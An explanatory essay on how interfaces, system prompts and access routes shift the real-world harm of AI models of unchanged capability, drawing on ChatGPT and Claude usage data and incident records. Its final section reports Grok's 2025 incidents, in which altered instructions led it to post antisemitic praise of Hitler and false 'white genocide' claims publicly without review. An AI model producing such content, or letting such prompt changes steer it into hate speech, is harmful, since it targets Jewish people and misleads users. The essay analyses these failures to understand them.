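# How interface and framing changes shift the real-world risk of AI models whose capability stays the same

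## What an interface is and how it can change risk

The interface of an AI model is everything between the model and its users, or between the model and the world: screens and buttons, default settings, standing instructions, the tools the model can operate, and the rules on who may have access. Companies often put one model behind several interfaces at once. A programmer may reach it by writing code, a member of the public through a phone app, and a shopper through a help window on a retailer's website that never names the model. The resulting harm can differ greatly between these interfaces even though the model's measured abilities are the same. AI companies' safety policies mostly focus on those abilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that these policies set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only the source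 of the risk, but none for the risk itself.

### The parts of a deployed model

Suppose a tenant has mould on the bathroom tiles and owns bleach and a glass cleaner that contains ammonia. Mixing the two releases a toxic gas. The tenant asks an AI what will get the mould off.

The model is the trained network, separate from any product built around it. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, fix how it responds to a given input. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent boundary between a model and the product that contains it. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that an AI system adds other components, including an interface. The European Commission also counts an interface as a component of the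 system under the EU's AI Act. Where the boundary falls can affect who is found at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because parts of their application had drawn the material out of the model.

Capability is what a model can do when someone asks it well. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, defines it as what a model can reliably do "given specified inputs and conditions". The model in the tenant's case has the relevant capability if it reliably answers no, and explains why, when someone asks whether bleach and ammonia are safe together. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 questions about household chemicals, and normally involves no human user.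 A model could answer all 500 questions correctly and the tenant could still end up in hospital because they didn't think to mention the glass cleaner.

An application programming interface (API) lets developers send requests to a model from their own code. A maker of cleaning products might use one to build a stain adviser. A consumer app, such as ChatGPT, is a finished product that anyone can use without writing code. The operator of either product can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation and that the user usually does not see. If the system prompt asks for one-sentence answers, the model may leave out the warning about ammonia. *System prompts*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, says that the company's web, desktop and mobile apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and that updates to this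 prompt do not apply to the API. The same Claude model can therefore behave differently in the apps and through the API. Framing is narrower and refers to the wording of a request or the way an answer appears to its reader. "Is it safe to mix these?" and "What is the strongest mix?" are two framings of nearly the same question.

A harness is software that gives a model tools, memory and permission to act over many steps. With a harness, the model could order the tenant's cleaning products instead of naming them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that assembles what the model sees, handles its tool calls, checks its outputs and decides when to retry or stop. The paper cites leaderboard figures showing that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark,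 in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Six leading models, all in the standard harness, differed by only 4.9 points.

Other studies have found smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, swapped harnesses around the same models and found that the share of tasks solved differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. Only the largest difference could be distinguished from chance. The amount of text the models processed per solved task, which drives cost, differed up to 40-fold. The type of task probably explains part of the disagreement between studies. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models ranked under different harnesses, with higher scores for more similar rankings. The score was 0.85 on a benchmark of reproducing published research but 0.15 on one of web browsing, though the second figure has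 a very wide margin of error. A harness can therefore matter a lot for measured performance, but a large effect shouldn't be assumed in any particular case.

Elicitation means drawing out the ability a model already has, through prompting, tools or skilled use. A chemist would get a better answer from the same model than the tenant would, because the chemist would list every bottle in the cupboard. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration.

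Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use. The tenant would otherwise use a web search and the label on the bottle, so if the label already says not to mix the product with ammonia, the model may add little. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies the term to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to help for people who want to do harm. RAND's broader meaning suits a comparison of interfaces better because most users of a popular product don't want to do harm.

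### A rough accounting of expected harm

A simple product of four terms helps to keep capability and interface apart. It is a device made up for the present discussion, not an established formula:

expected harm = people who can use the system × risky uses per person × chance that a use ends in harm × size of the harm

Murray and colleagues, at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, use a similar calculation. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage from each success. The calculation above starts instead with everyone who can use the system, because much of the harm in question happens to people like the tenant.

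Capability acts mainly on the last two terms, the chance of harm and its size. In deliberate misuse, a more capable model makes a plan more likely to work and may increase the harm it can do. For honest questions, a more capable model usually lowers the chance of harm because it makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Capability can also raise the number of attempts. A companion study from SaferAI, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), counts "volume uplift", the extra attacks that AI lets people launch, separately from the higher success rate of each attack. The interface acts most directly on the first two terms, who can use the system and how often they do something risky with it. But it also affects the chance of harm, through a displayed warning or a filter, and the size of the harm, if the output goes straight to a large audience. Much of the difficulty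 in interpreting real cases arises because capability and the interface both affect the chance of harm.

The table shows the product calculated with invented numbers. Each harm has a size of one, so the product is the number of harmful events.

| | Developers with an API | Public with an app |
|---|---|---|
| People who can use the system | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Risky uses per person | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
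| Risky uses in total | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a use ends in harm | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Harmful events | 2 | 1,000 |

In this example, the average app user has a tenth as many risky uses as the average developer, and each is half as likely to cause harm, so the average app user causes one-twentieth as many harmful events. The app still produces 500 times as many in total because it has 10,000 times as many users. A safeguard (a refusal, filter, account check or limit meant to stop harmful use) would have to prevent 998 of the app's 1,000 harmful events to bring the total down to two, the same number developers cause.

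Real ratios of app users to developers are less extreme. At its October 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) reported that 4 million developers had built with its technology and that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, or 200 users for each developer. *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026), a Serbian news item, reported that the weekly figure had passed 1.2 billion by September 2026. At 200 to 1, with the other invented numbers unchanged, the app would cause ten times the harm of the API instead of 500 times. Even that comparison understates the API's harm, since developers build products that have users of their own.

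Because the terms multiply, the risk can't be split into a fixed share from capability and a fixed share from the interface. If a new model doubles the chance that a risky use ends in harm, it adds two harmful events behind the API and a thousand in the app.

Multiplying averages gives the right total only if the terms do not rise and fall together. If the people with the most risky uses are also the most likely to succeed, the true figure is higher. The product also counts harm that would have happened anyway. If 900 of the 1,000 app users would have mixed the same chemicals after a web search, the app is responsible for only the other 100. Murray and colleagues account for this by first estimating a baseline with little or no use of AI. The calculation also leaves out benefits, although an app that persuades many thousands of tenants not to mix bleach and ammonia prevents a good deal of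 harm.

If a model cannot do a task at all, reaching more people does not increase the risk of harms that depend on the model doing that task. Wider reach can still increase harm from the model's failures, such as bad advice. It is also hard to establish that a model cannot do a task. *Frontier Lag* recounts an observation by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that models which fail a task without tools or supporting software often succeed with better elicitation.

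At the other extreme, some harms are so large that a single successful attack is a catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 highly skilled people can use a model, that each makes an average of 0.01 attempts at a catastrophic attack, that an attempt succeeds with probability 0.02, and that a success harms 10 million people. The expected number of people harmed is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for all the app users. Yet the expected number of successful attacks is only 0.01, so about 99 times in 100 the incident record would show no harm. The EU's code for makers of general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers both patterns. It lists dependence on capability and dependence on reach as separate characteristics of a risk, and adds "asymmetric impact" for risks that a small number of actors can set off. For these risks, keeping the model away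 from a few dozen people may reduce expected harm more than any redesign of the public app.

### Four routes from interface to harm

The most obvious way an interface changes risk is by changing how many people can use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it usable in practice. Anyone may download Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, but the paper estimates that the graphics processors needed to run it cost $200,000 or more. A free chat window for the same model removes that barrier for everyone with a browser. As access widens, more people benefit from the model and more people might misuse it. An interface can also restrict use. The operator of an API can monitor requests, limit their rate and block accounts, but can't do any of this once someone runs a downloaded copy on their own machine.

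A person may have access to a model and still not know what to ask. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a well-designed interface lets people without technical training complete technical tasks, and that some of those people are malicious. A button is even easier to use than a chat box because the user doesn't have to put the request into words. Easier interfaces increase the number of risky uses and, where lack of skill was the obstacle, the chance that those uses succeed. For the tenant, though, an easier interface may reduce risk, because an app that accepts a photograph of the cupboard could pick up the ammonia that a typed question left out.

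An interface can also change how much users trust an answer. The same sentence about bleach can appear with a source and a visible warning, or alone under the logo of a familiar shop. A benchmark that scores only the sentence would rate both the same, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on what the user does after reading it. Too little trust in a correct warning can be as harmful as too much trust in a wrong answer.

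The last way an interface can change risk is by giving a model the power to act or publish. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "affordances" for an AI system's resources and opportunities to affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code, and notes that they partly determine how close the system comes to the limit of its capability. A model that can only write text needs a person to carry out each step, and that person may notice something wrong. Removing the person can raise the chance of harm even if the model stays the same. The power to publish affects the size of the harm. Solaiman and colleagues remark that the impact of AI-generated disinformation is limited by its distribution.

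### Questions to ask of each case

Real events seldom change one thing at a time, so the same four questions apply to every launch, incident and trial. The first is what changed, which could be a button, a system prompt, a price or the list of people with access. The second is whether the model changed as well. Companies often release a new model and a new product together, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that the model beneath an interface can change without notice. The third is what the comparison is. The same model through an API, last month's version of the app and an ordinary web search are very different baselines, and we can infer little about the others from a result against one. The fourth is how large the effect was and out of how many uses, because a thousand reports of harm may reflect a high rate in a small product or a tiny rate in an enormous one.

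A change in harm that follows an interface change may have other causes. A launch brings press coverage, which attracts both users and people looking for failures. People who write code against an API differ from people who download an app, so a difference in harm between the two groups may come from the users rather than the interface. Randomised trials remove much of this doubt by assigning participants to conditions at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names several weaknesses of such trials: members of the control group use a chatbot anyway, the company updates the model halfway through, or participants ignore the instructions on how to use the AI. It recommends keeping the model version the same throughout a study and treating any single result as evidence about one configuration.

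Outside researchers can find it hard even to identify the configuration. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of its apps' core system prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. A researcher who copies the public text into the API may therefore be testing a configuration that many app users never encounter.

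## The same models in a chat app and behind an API

### November 2022

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a free chat window, to the public. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced it as an early demo and a research release. In a blog post, software developer Willison (2025) reports that it gained a million users in five days. Programmers used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, mainly through the API. The online overview *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* quotes a June 2022 message from Altman saying that GPT-3 had passed a million signups after about 24 months, nearly 150 times as long.

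OpenAI had not planned for ChatGPT's popularity. Citing Forbes, Willison says the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of tools for particular fields, and returned to it only after those tools failed to catch on among its own staff. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, expected people to find it intuitive but did not expect it to become popular with the general public.

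One reason for the surprise is that the staff didn't think they had built a much more capable model. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Schulman said the models didn't differ much in raw ability on standard benchmarks, but ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Altman has since recalled that OpenAI kept urging developers to build a chat product on the API, but nobody quite did.

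The launch changed the model as well as the interface, so it does not isolate the interface's effect. Staff told MIT Technology Review that they had added some conversational data and adjusted the training process, and that the conversational data helped a great deal. The model behind the chat window therefore had different weights from related models on the API. Schulman's remark about benchmarks is an insider's summary without scores, and the standard benchmarks of the time mostly posed single questions, so a model could become much better at holding a conversation without scoring higher on them.

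The terms of access also changed. ChatGPT was free, while API customers paid for each piece of text. OpenAI had a waiting list for GPT-3 at first, and for a long time its rules kept API customers from building many kinds of chatbot. Nobody built ChatGPT earlier, perhaps in part because OpenAI would not have approved it. Press coverage then brought in more users, whose screenshots led to more coverage. We can't say how much of the growth came from the chat format, the training on dialogue, the price or the publicity.

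The launch still shows that benchmark scores were a poor guide to how many people would use a model. Almost a year of API access to similar models had not led to adoption on this scale. The number of people who could use the system, which is one factor in expected harm, rose enormously while benchmark scores hardly changed. The adoption figures do not measure how often those people did something risky, or how often it ended in harm.

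### Training a model to follow instructions

A language model that has had only its first round of training, without the later training that made ChatGPT easy to talk to, continues whatever text it receives. If the tenant with the mouldy tiles had typed "How do I get mould off bathroom tiles?" into the original GPT-3, the model might have answered, or it might have produced four more questions about bathrooms, because lists of questions are common on the web. Experienced users learned to write an opening whose most natural continuation was the answer they wanted.

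In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a set of models meant to remove the need for that trick. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the models' attempts from best to worst, and OpenAI used both the examples and the rankings to train GPT-3 further. Raters preferred the answers of a far smaller InstructGPT model to those of the full-size GPT-3.

At the time, a model's benchmark performance depended mainly on its size, so the result meant that a weaker model could be more useful than a stronger one if it did what people asked. But preferences don't measure capability, since raters may like an answer for its tone or layout. The comparison also didn't measure what anyone would have done with the answers.

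InstructGPT is hard to classify as a change to the model or to the interface. Its training altered the weights, and so changed the model, but the practical effect was close to that of a better interface because it took over work that users had previously done themselves. If capability is what a model can do when someone asks it well, the instruction training added little capability but greatly increased the number of people who could ask well enough. That applies to harmful requests too, although developers can use the same kind of training to teach a model to refuse them.

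Results still depend partly on the user's skill at asking. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, and found that the experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap shrank to about 3 points when the company compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 points after it also allowed for differences in model, purpose and country. Claude itself judged whether conversations succeeded, and people who get poor results tend to leave, so the experienced group consists partly of people for whom the product worked from the start. Even taken at face value, the gap is modest, and a newcomer to a chat app now gets most of what a practised user gets on ordinary tasks.

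### What people use ChatGPT for

ChatGPT's users in 2026 are a different population from the enthusiasts of 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the product by July 2025. The team, economists at OpenAI and two American universities, used software to classify a sample of conversations so that no person needed to read them. Work-related use grew steadily, but non-work use grew faster, rising from 53% to more than 70% of messages in about a year. OpenAI's summary of the study puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations and classifies 49% of use as asking for information or advice, 40% as getting the model to do something, and 11% as expressing thoughts or feelings.

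OpenAI now publishes a larger series, *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026. A language model classifies a million messages a month from adult users of the individual plans. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), an article on a marketing news site, reports from the spreadsheets that the work-related share of requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over those 27 months. Help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and questions about health and fitness, rose from 26.1% to 28.1% and became the largest category. Requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%.

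The mix of users changed along with the purposes. The share of requests from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% at the start of the series to 51.8% at the end, and the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

The exact levels are less reliable than the direction. OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample, and Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, points out that the new series is inconsistent with the 2025 study. It puts non-work requests at 67.8% in September 2026, below the more than 70% that Chatterji and colleagues found for mid-2025. The drop in programming is also partly due to the exclusion of Codex, OpenAI's separate coding product, because requests from programmers who moved there from the chat window are no longer counted. And since total requests are growing fast, the number of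 requests in a category can rise even as its share falls.

Even within one app, people on free and paid plans use the model differently. In September 2026, about three-quarters of requests on ChatGPT's free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a paid plan. The plans attract different people, so this doesn't prove that price changes what anyone asks. Still, a company that opens a free tier should expect a different mix of requests than its paying customers send, and therefore a different mix of risks.

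New features also change the mix of requests. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) links the growth in media requests to the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. That release both improved the product's capabilities and gave people a new reason to use it.

### The app and the API compared

OpenAI's series covers only the app. The best public comparison of the two routes comes from Anthropic, which has data on both. For the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) drew a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer app, and a million records from its API, all from one week in November 2025. Claude then classified each one. In a "directive" exchange, the user hands over a task and the model completes it with little back-and-forth. The "automated" category includes both directive exchanges and those in which the user hands over a task and returns only to give feedback.

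| Share of use, November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 46% | 74% |
| Directive | 32% | 64% |
| Automated | 45% | about 75% |
| Teaching and coursework tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Tasks that Claude judged successful | 67% | 49% |

Personal matters made up 35% of conversations in the app but less than 26% on the API, where work accounted for 74% and coursework for some of the rest. The app also had more conversations in which people sought counselling, health information or advice about their own lives. Its users were more likely to bring tasks they could not have done alone. This matters for uplift because these users gain an ability from the model, whereas someone who could have done the task anyway only saves time. They are also less likely to notice when the answer is wrong.

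The directive share differed by 32 points between the app and the API. That is much more than it moved within the app during 2025, when it rose from 27% in January to 39% in August and fell back to 32% in November. The gap is also consistent with Anthropic's earlier figures from September 2025, when it reported automated patterns in 77% of business uses of the API and in about half of use on Claude.ai.

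The success rates are harder to interpret. The same family of models appears to work better in a chat app, and Anthropic suggests that people in a conversation can clarify and correct course. Part of the 18-point gap may also come from how the data is recorded rather than from how the models performed. An app record can be a whole conversation, but Anthropic receives API requests one at a time, without links to earlier exchanges. Each API record is therefore one prompt and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so a job that succeeds on its sixth step could appear in the API data as unfinished.

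In the API column, "work" can include questions from members of the public who reach the model through another company's product, as well as use by trained professionals. For example, a furniture shop might build a help window on the API, and a customer might ask it whether a varnish is safe around a baby. The shop would see this as customer service, but the customer is asking about a child's safety.

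Both routes had changed again by February 2026. Personal use of the app had risen from 35% to 42%, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes this partly to new, more casual users and partly to winter holidays at universities. Coding had shifted from the app to the API, where Claude Code, the company's coding product, had come to account for a large share of traffic. Claude Code splits one job into many small requests. The automated share of API traffic fell sharply over the same three months, but a change in the mix of requests could cause such a fall even if no customer changed their habits.

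So neither API users nor app users have a fixed profile that we can compare with the other. Use varies even with the day of the week. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, both in the chat app and in Cowork, a product for longer-running tasks. At weekends people turned from slide decks and marketing copy to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. The model and the app stayed the same, so the shift of almost 15 points came entirely from what people wanted. Some of the difference between app and API use must have the same source.

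### The same task in two products

The June edition also contains a comparison that comes closer to isolating the product's effect. Anthropic scored how much decision-making users left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5, in Claude Code and in the chat products. Users left more to Claude in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of that difference arose because people make different things in Claude Code and in chat, and the rest remained when they were making the same kind of thing.

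Requests for blog posts were similar in the chat products and in Claude Code. In the chat products, the median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human message.

A stronger model could explain this gap, since people might trust it with more. Claude Code uses Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. To check, Anthropic compared only conversations on Sonnet, a cheaper line. Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher, about 70% of the overall gap. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model here.

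Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, but nobody assigned users to products at random. People who open a coding tool to write a blog post are unusual, and they may be inclined to delegate in any product. A 5-point scale that a model fills in is also an imprecise measure. Still, someone who reads 13 drafts has 13 chances to catch a mistake, compared with one for someone who sends a single message and collects the result. If the product has even part of the effect that Anthropic attributes to it, it changes the chance that an error gets through, even though the model is the same. The effect is much larger in the later move from chat to agents that act on their own.

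The usage data suggest that the two routes carry different dangers, though they do not measure those dangers. More of the app's risk comes from people acting on advice about their own health, money or relationships, while more of the API's comes from output that nobody reads before it goes out. Anthropic found that writing personalised sales emails to businesses made up 0.47% of API records in November 2025. By February 2026, sales and outreach and automated trading were the two kinds of API workflow whose share had at least doubled in three months. Software that writes personalised sales emails in bulk needs little change to write fraudulent ones.

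### Records of harm

To measure actual harm as well as exposure, we need records of things that went wrong. Several kinds exist, and they differ in how much information they include about whether the model was used through a chat app or an API.

OpenAI has published estimates of the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose messages show signs of a mental-health crisis. These estimates clearly apply to the app, and they are unusual in being shares of a known population. But a sign of crisis in a conversation isn't evidence that the conversation caused it. People in distress also write to friends, post on forums and use search engines, and any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many people in distress among them. To show that ChatGPT made things worse or better, we would need to know how similar people fared without it. There is also no comparable estimate for people who use an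 OpenAI model through another company's app.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on malicious use of their models, describing operations they detected, such as fraud or hacking campaigns, and how they responded. A case may show whether the culprits used a chat window, a coding tool or the API. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and can include only those they detected. A rise in published cases may mean more misuse or better detection.

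Two public collections gather incidents from across the industry. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, mostly of press reports, which its editors review. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, finds news articles automatically. Both cover harms that no company would report voluntarily. But because both draw mainly on news reports, they share a limitation. Reporters usually name the product but seldom explain which model it runs on or how it accesses that model.

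Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected user discussions of seven chatbots from 51 Reddit forums between ChatGPT's launch and June 2025. Filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They used a language model to sort the complaints by the seven properties of trustworthy AI in a framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Complaints about wrong or unreliable answers were the most common, but other complaints varied by product. Users associated GPT more with safety and fairness problems, Gemini with privacy, and Claude with security.

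The complaints include annoyances and near misses that newspapers would never report. Li and colleagues also found gaps between the risks that technical studies stress and those that users raise, which supports the concern that laboratory tests diverge from users' experience. But the patterns do not show which product is more dangerous. Much of Claude's following is made up of programmers, who notice security problems. Because the researchers collected top-ranking posts, the data include only complaints that were popular or appeared beneath a popular post. The automatic sorting chose the right category for 87% of the 200 entries that were also labelled by hand.

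We can't sort these complaints by route of access either, because the study sorts them by brand, and a single brand can be available through dozens of interfaces. "GPT" covers both ChatGPT and anything developers built on the GPT models. Llama, Mistral and Qwen are models that people can download, so a complaint about one of them may concern a copy on someone's own computer, a hosted chat page or a start-up's app.

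### Why counts are not rates

Even a very small share of ChatGPT's traffic is a large number of messages. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the United Nations University's summary of the 2025 usage study, reports that 1.9% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection, or 47.5 million of the 2.5 billion sent each day. Those messages are ordinary use, but a similarly low rate of harm would also mean many incidents.

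ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Suppose, with invented rates, that one in 1,000 of them has a harmful conversation in a given week. That makes 800,000 people. Now suppose that a small company's companion app, built on the API, has a million weekly users, and that five in every 1,000 have a harmful conversation. That makes 5,000 people. ChatGPT has 160 times as many cases, but a companion app user is five times as likely to have a harmful conversation.

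Suppose further that one case in 10,000 ends up in the news. An incident database would then gain 80 entries for ChatGPT and, on average, half an entry for the companion app. A reader who ranked products by entries would put ChatGPT far ahead and might not find the companion app at all. The number of entries is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = users × harmful incidents per user × chance that an incident is reported

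We can't recover the middle term on the right from the left-hand side alone. Data on the number of users would help, but we still wouldn't know the chance of a report, and there is good reason to think it differs between routes.

Press attention is the most obvious difference. Because ChatGPT is so well known, a death or lawsuit connected with it is news around the world, while the same event in an obscure app may get a paragraph in a local paper. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also posts many of its replies publicly on the social network X, where any journalist can find a bad one, while a bad answer inside an insurer's internal software leaves no public trace. Incident collections therefore probably overstate the share of harm that comes from famous consumer apps. These apps may also attract more false or exaggerated reports, which would inflate their share further.

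Harm from products that other companies build on an API is hard to attribute. If a tutoring app gives a child dangerous advice, the parents will blame the app. They may have no way to find out that it runs on Claude or GPT, and the app's operator may have changed models since. Any record of the harm will then name only the operator, if there is a record at all. The operator's system prompt may also have contributed more to the harm than the model did.

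Limited logging affects what the companies themselves can find. Some harm is visible only across many messages, as when a person sinks further into a delusion over several weeks, or a criminal splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. In the API data behind the Economic Index, each exchange stands alone, so neither pattern would show. In the app data, a whole conversation is available. Anyone who searched both datasets for such harm would find more in the app even if it were equally common on the API. (A company's misuse investigators may work with fuller records than its economists do.)

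The usage data have gaps, some of them where risk is likely to be high. OpenAI's series excludes users who say they are minors, people who deleted their accounts, and people who opted out of having their conversations used for training, which someone planning a crime has good reason to do. To protect privacy, OpenAI also suppresses any figure based on 100 or fewer requests. In a monthly sample of a million, 100 requests is 0.01%, so at 2.5 billion messages a day, a kind of use could account for about 250,000 messages daily and still go unreported. The published categories are also broad topics, with none for misuse.

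Even with perfect records, the result can depend on the choice of denominator. Suppose a gang sends 200,000 requests through one API account to write scam messages. This could count as one incident, as one bad account among a few million, or as 200,000 harmful requests among many billions. The number of people is a natural denominator for a chat app, where each account usually belongs to one person, but an API account may belong to a hobbyist or to a bank with ten million customers. A rate per account would make the API look dangerous, and a rate per request would make it look safe, since automated jobs produce huge numbers of harmless requests.

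None of these public records allows a direct comparison of incident rates between chat apps and APIs. The usage studies report totals or shares of use but no incidents, while the incident collections don't count uses and mostly don't record the route of access. OpenAI's mental-health estimates have a numerator and a denominator for the app, but there are no equivalent figures for the API. Claims that either the consumer app or the API is more dangerous are currently based on arguments about who uses each one and how.

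A usable comparison would take one model version, apply a single definition of harm to records of equal length from both routes, and report the number of people and requests behind each. It would also have to compare people with similar purposes, or the weekend effect alone could overwhelm the result. Only the developers hold such data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the information on real use, and that the public datasets available to everyone else lean towards casual conversations. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. The same arrangement could produce incident rates by route of access without exposing anyone's conversations, although the outside groups would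 still depend on the company to count the incidents.

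## Grok's changed instructions in 2025

For several hours in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. Incident records rarely show which part of a product went wrong, but xAI published a fairly detailed account of this incident, in which it blamed the instructions given to the model rather than the model itself.

### Sixteen hours in July

X users prompt Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and it replies publicly from its own account. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok, and on 8 July it was calling itself "MechaHitler". In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers complained that Grok had repeated, more than 100 times in an hour, a trope that neo-Nazis use against Jews.

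A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces xAI's full statement. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot" accidentally added a block of old instructions to the text the model received. xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 pm the next day, consistent with the 16 hours it reported. It said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

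The block contained 11 instructions, most of them harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI says it ran experiments to find which ones caused the problem and identified three. The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and a blog post by Willison quote the same three lines, so the wording of xAI's account is not in doubt.

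xAI's statement on the incident does not mention that the company had also just edited Grok's published system prompt. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to this weekend update, which told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July. This edit and the change xAI did describe pushed in the same direction at nearly the same time, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Both were changes to instructions, so the incident counts as an interface case whichever mattered more.

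### From an instruction to a public post

A chat model receives its input as a single block of text. The operator's software puts the system prompt at the top, marks where it ends, and adds the conversation below. The software sends all of this again for every reply because the model keeps nothing between replies. The model then writes its answer a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it.

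The system prompt would have some influence on a model even without special training, as the first paragraph of a letter influences the rest. Developers strengthen that influence by training models to obey the system prompt, and usually to put it ahead of the user's wishes when the two conflict. Businesses need this, since a bank can't use a model that drops the bank's rules whenever a customer objects. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so, as programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025), a company can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update.

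*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors and found mostly operating details, with much less about values or refusals. The effect of an instruction to match the tone of a post depends on the post, even though the instruction looks like another operating detail.

If someone writes a hateful post about a person with a Jewish surname and tags Grok, the software places the post and the thread above it beneath the instructions. The model then has to reflect a hateful tone. The order to be engaging counts against a refusal, which is about the least engaging reply possible, and the line about giving offence weakens any remaining caution. A hostile reply now best fits the instructions, and it goes out on X without anyone at xAI reading it first. The reply also joins the thread, so when the next person tags Grok there, the model's input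 includes its own hostile post. xAI described this loop when it said the instructions made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread.

In one exchange that CBS News reported, Grok had already made insinuations about a Jewish surname when a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok named Hitler. The question contains no slur, and "this problem" means nothing without the earlier posts in the thread, so a tester who put the question to the model alone would have learned very little.

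### The altered prompt in May

Two months earlier, on 14 May, Grok spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The claims were unrelated to users' questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not name the person responsible or release the altered text. Grok told users it had been instructed to accept the claim as real and to mention it even in unrelated answers, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* says that chatbots often invent such details. If the instruction was anything like that, the May failure was simpler than July's, because it required only that the model follow its prompt,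 with no hostile user involved.

xAI responded with three promises, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

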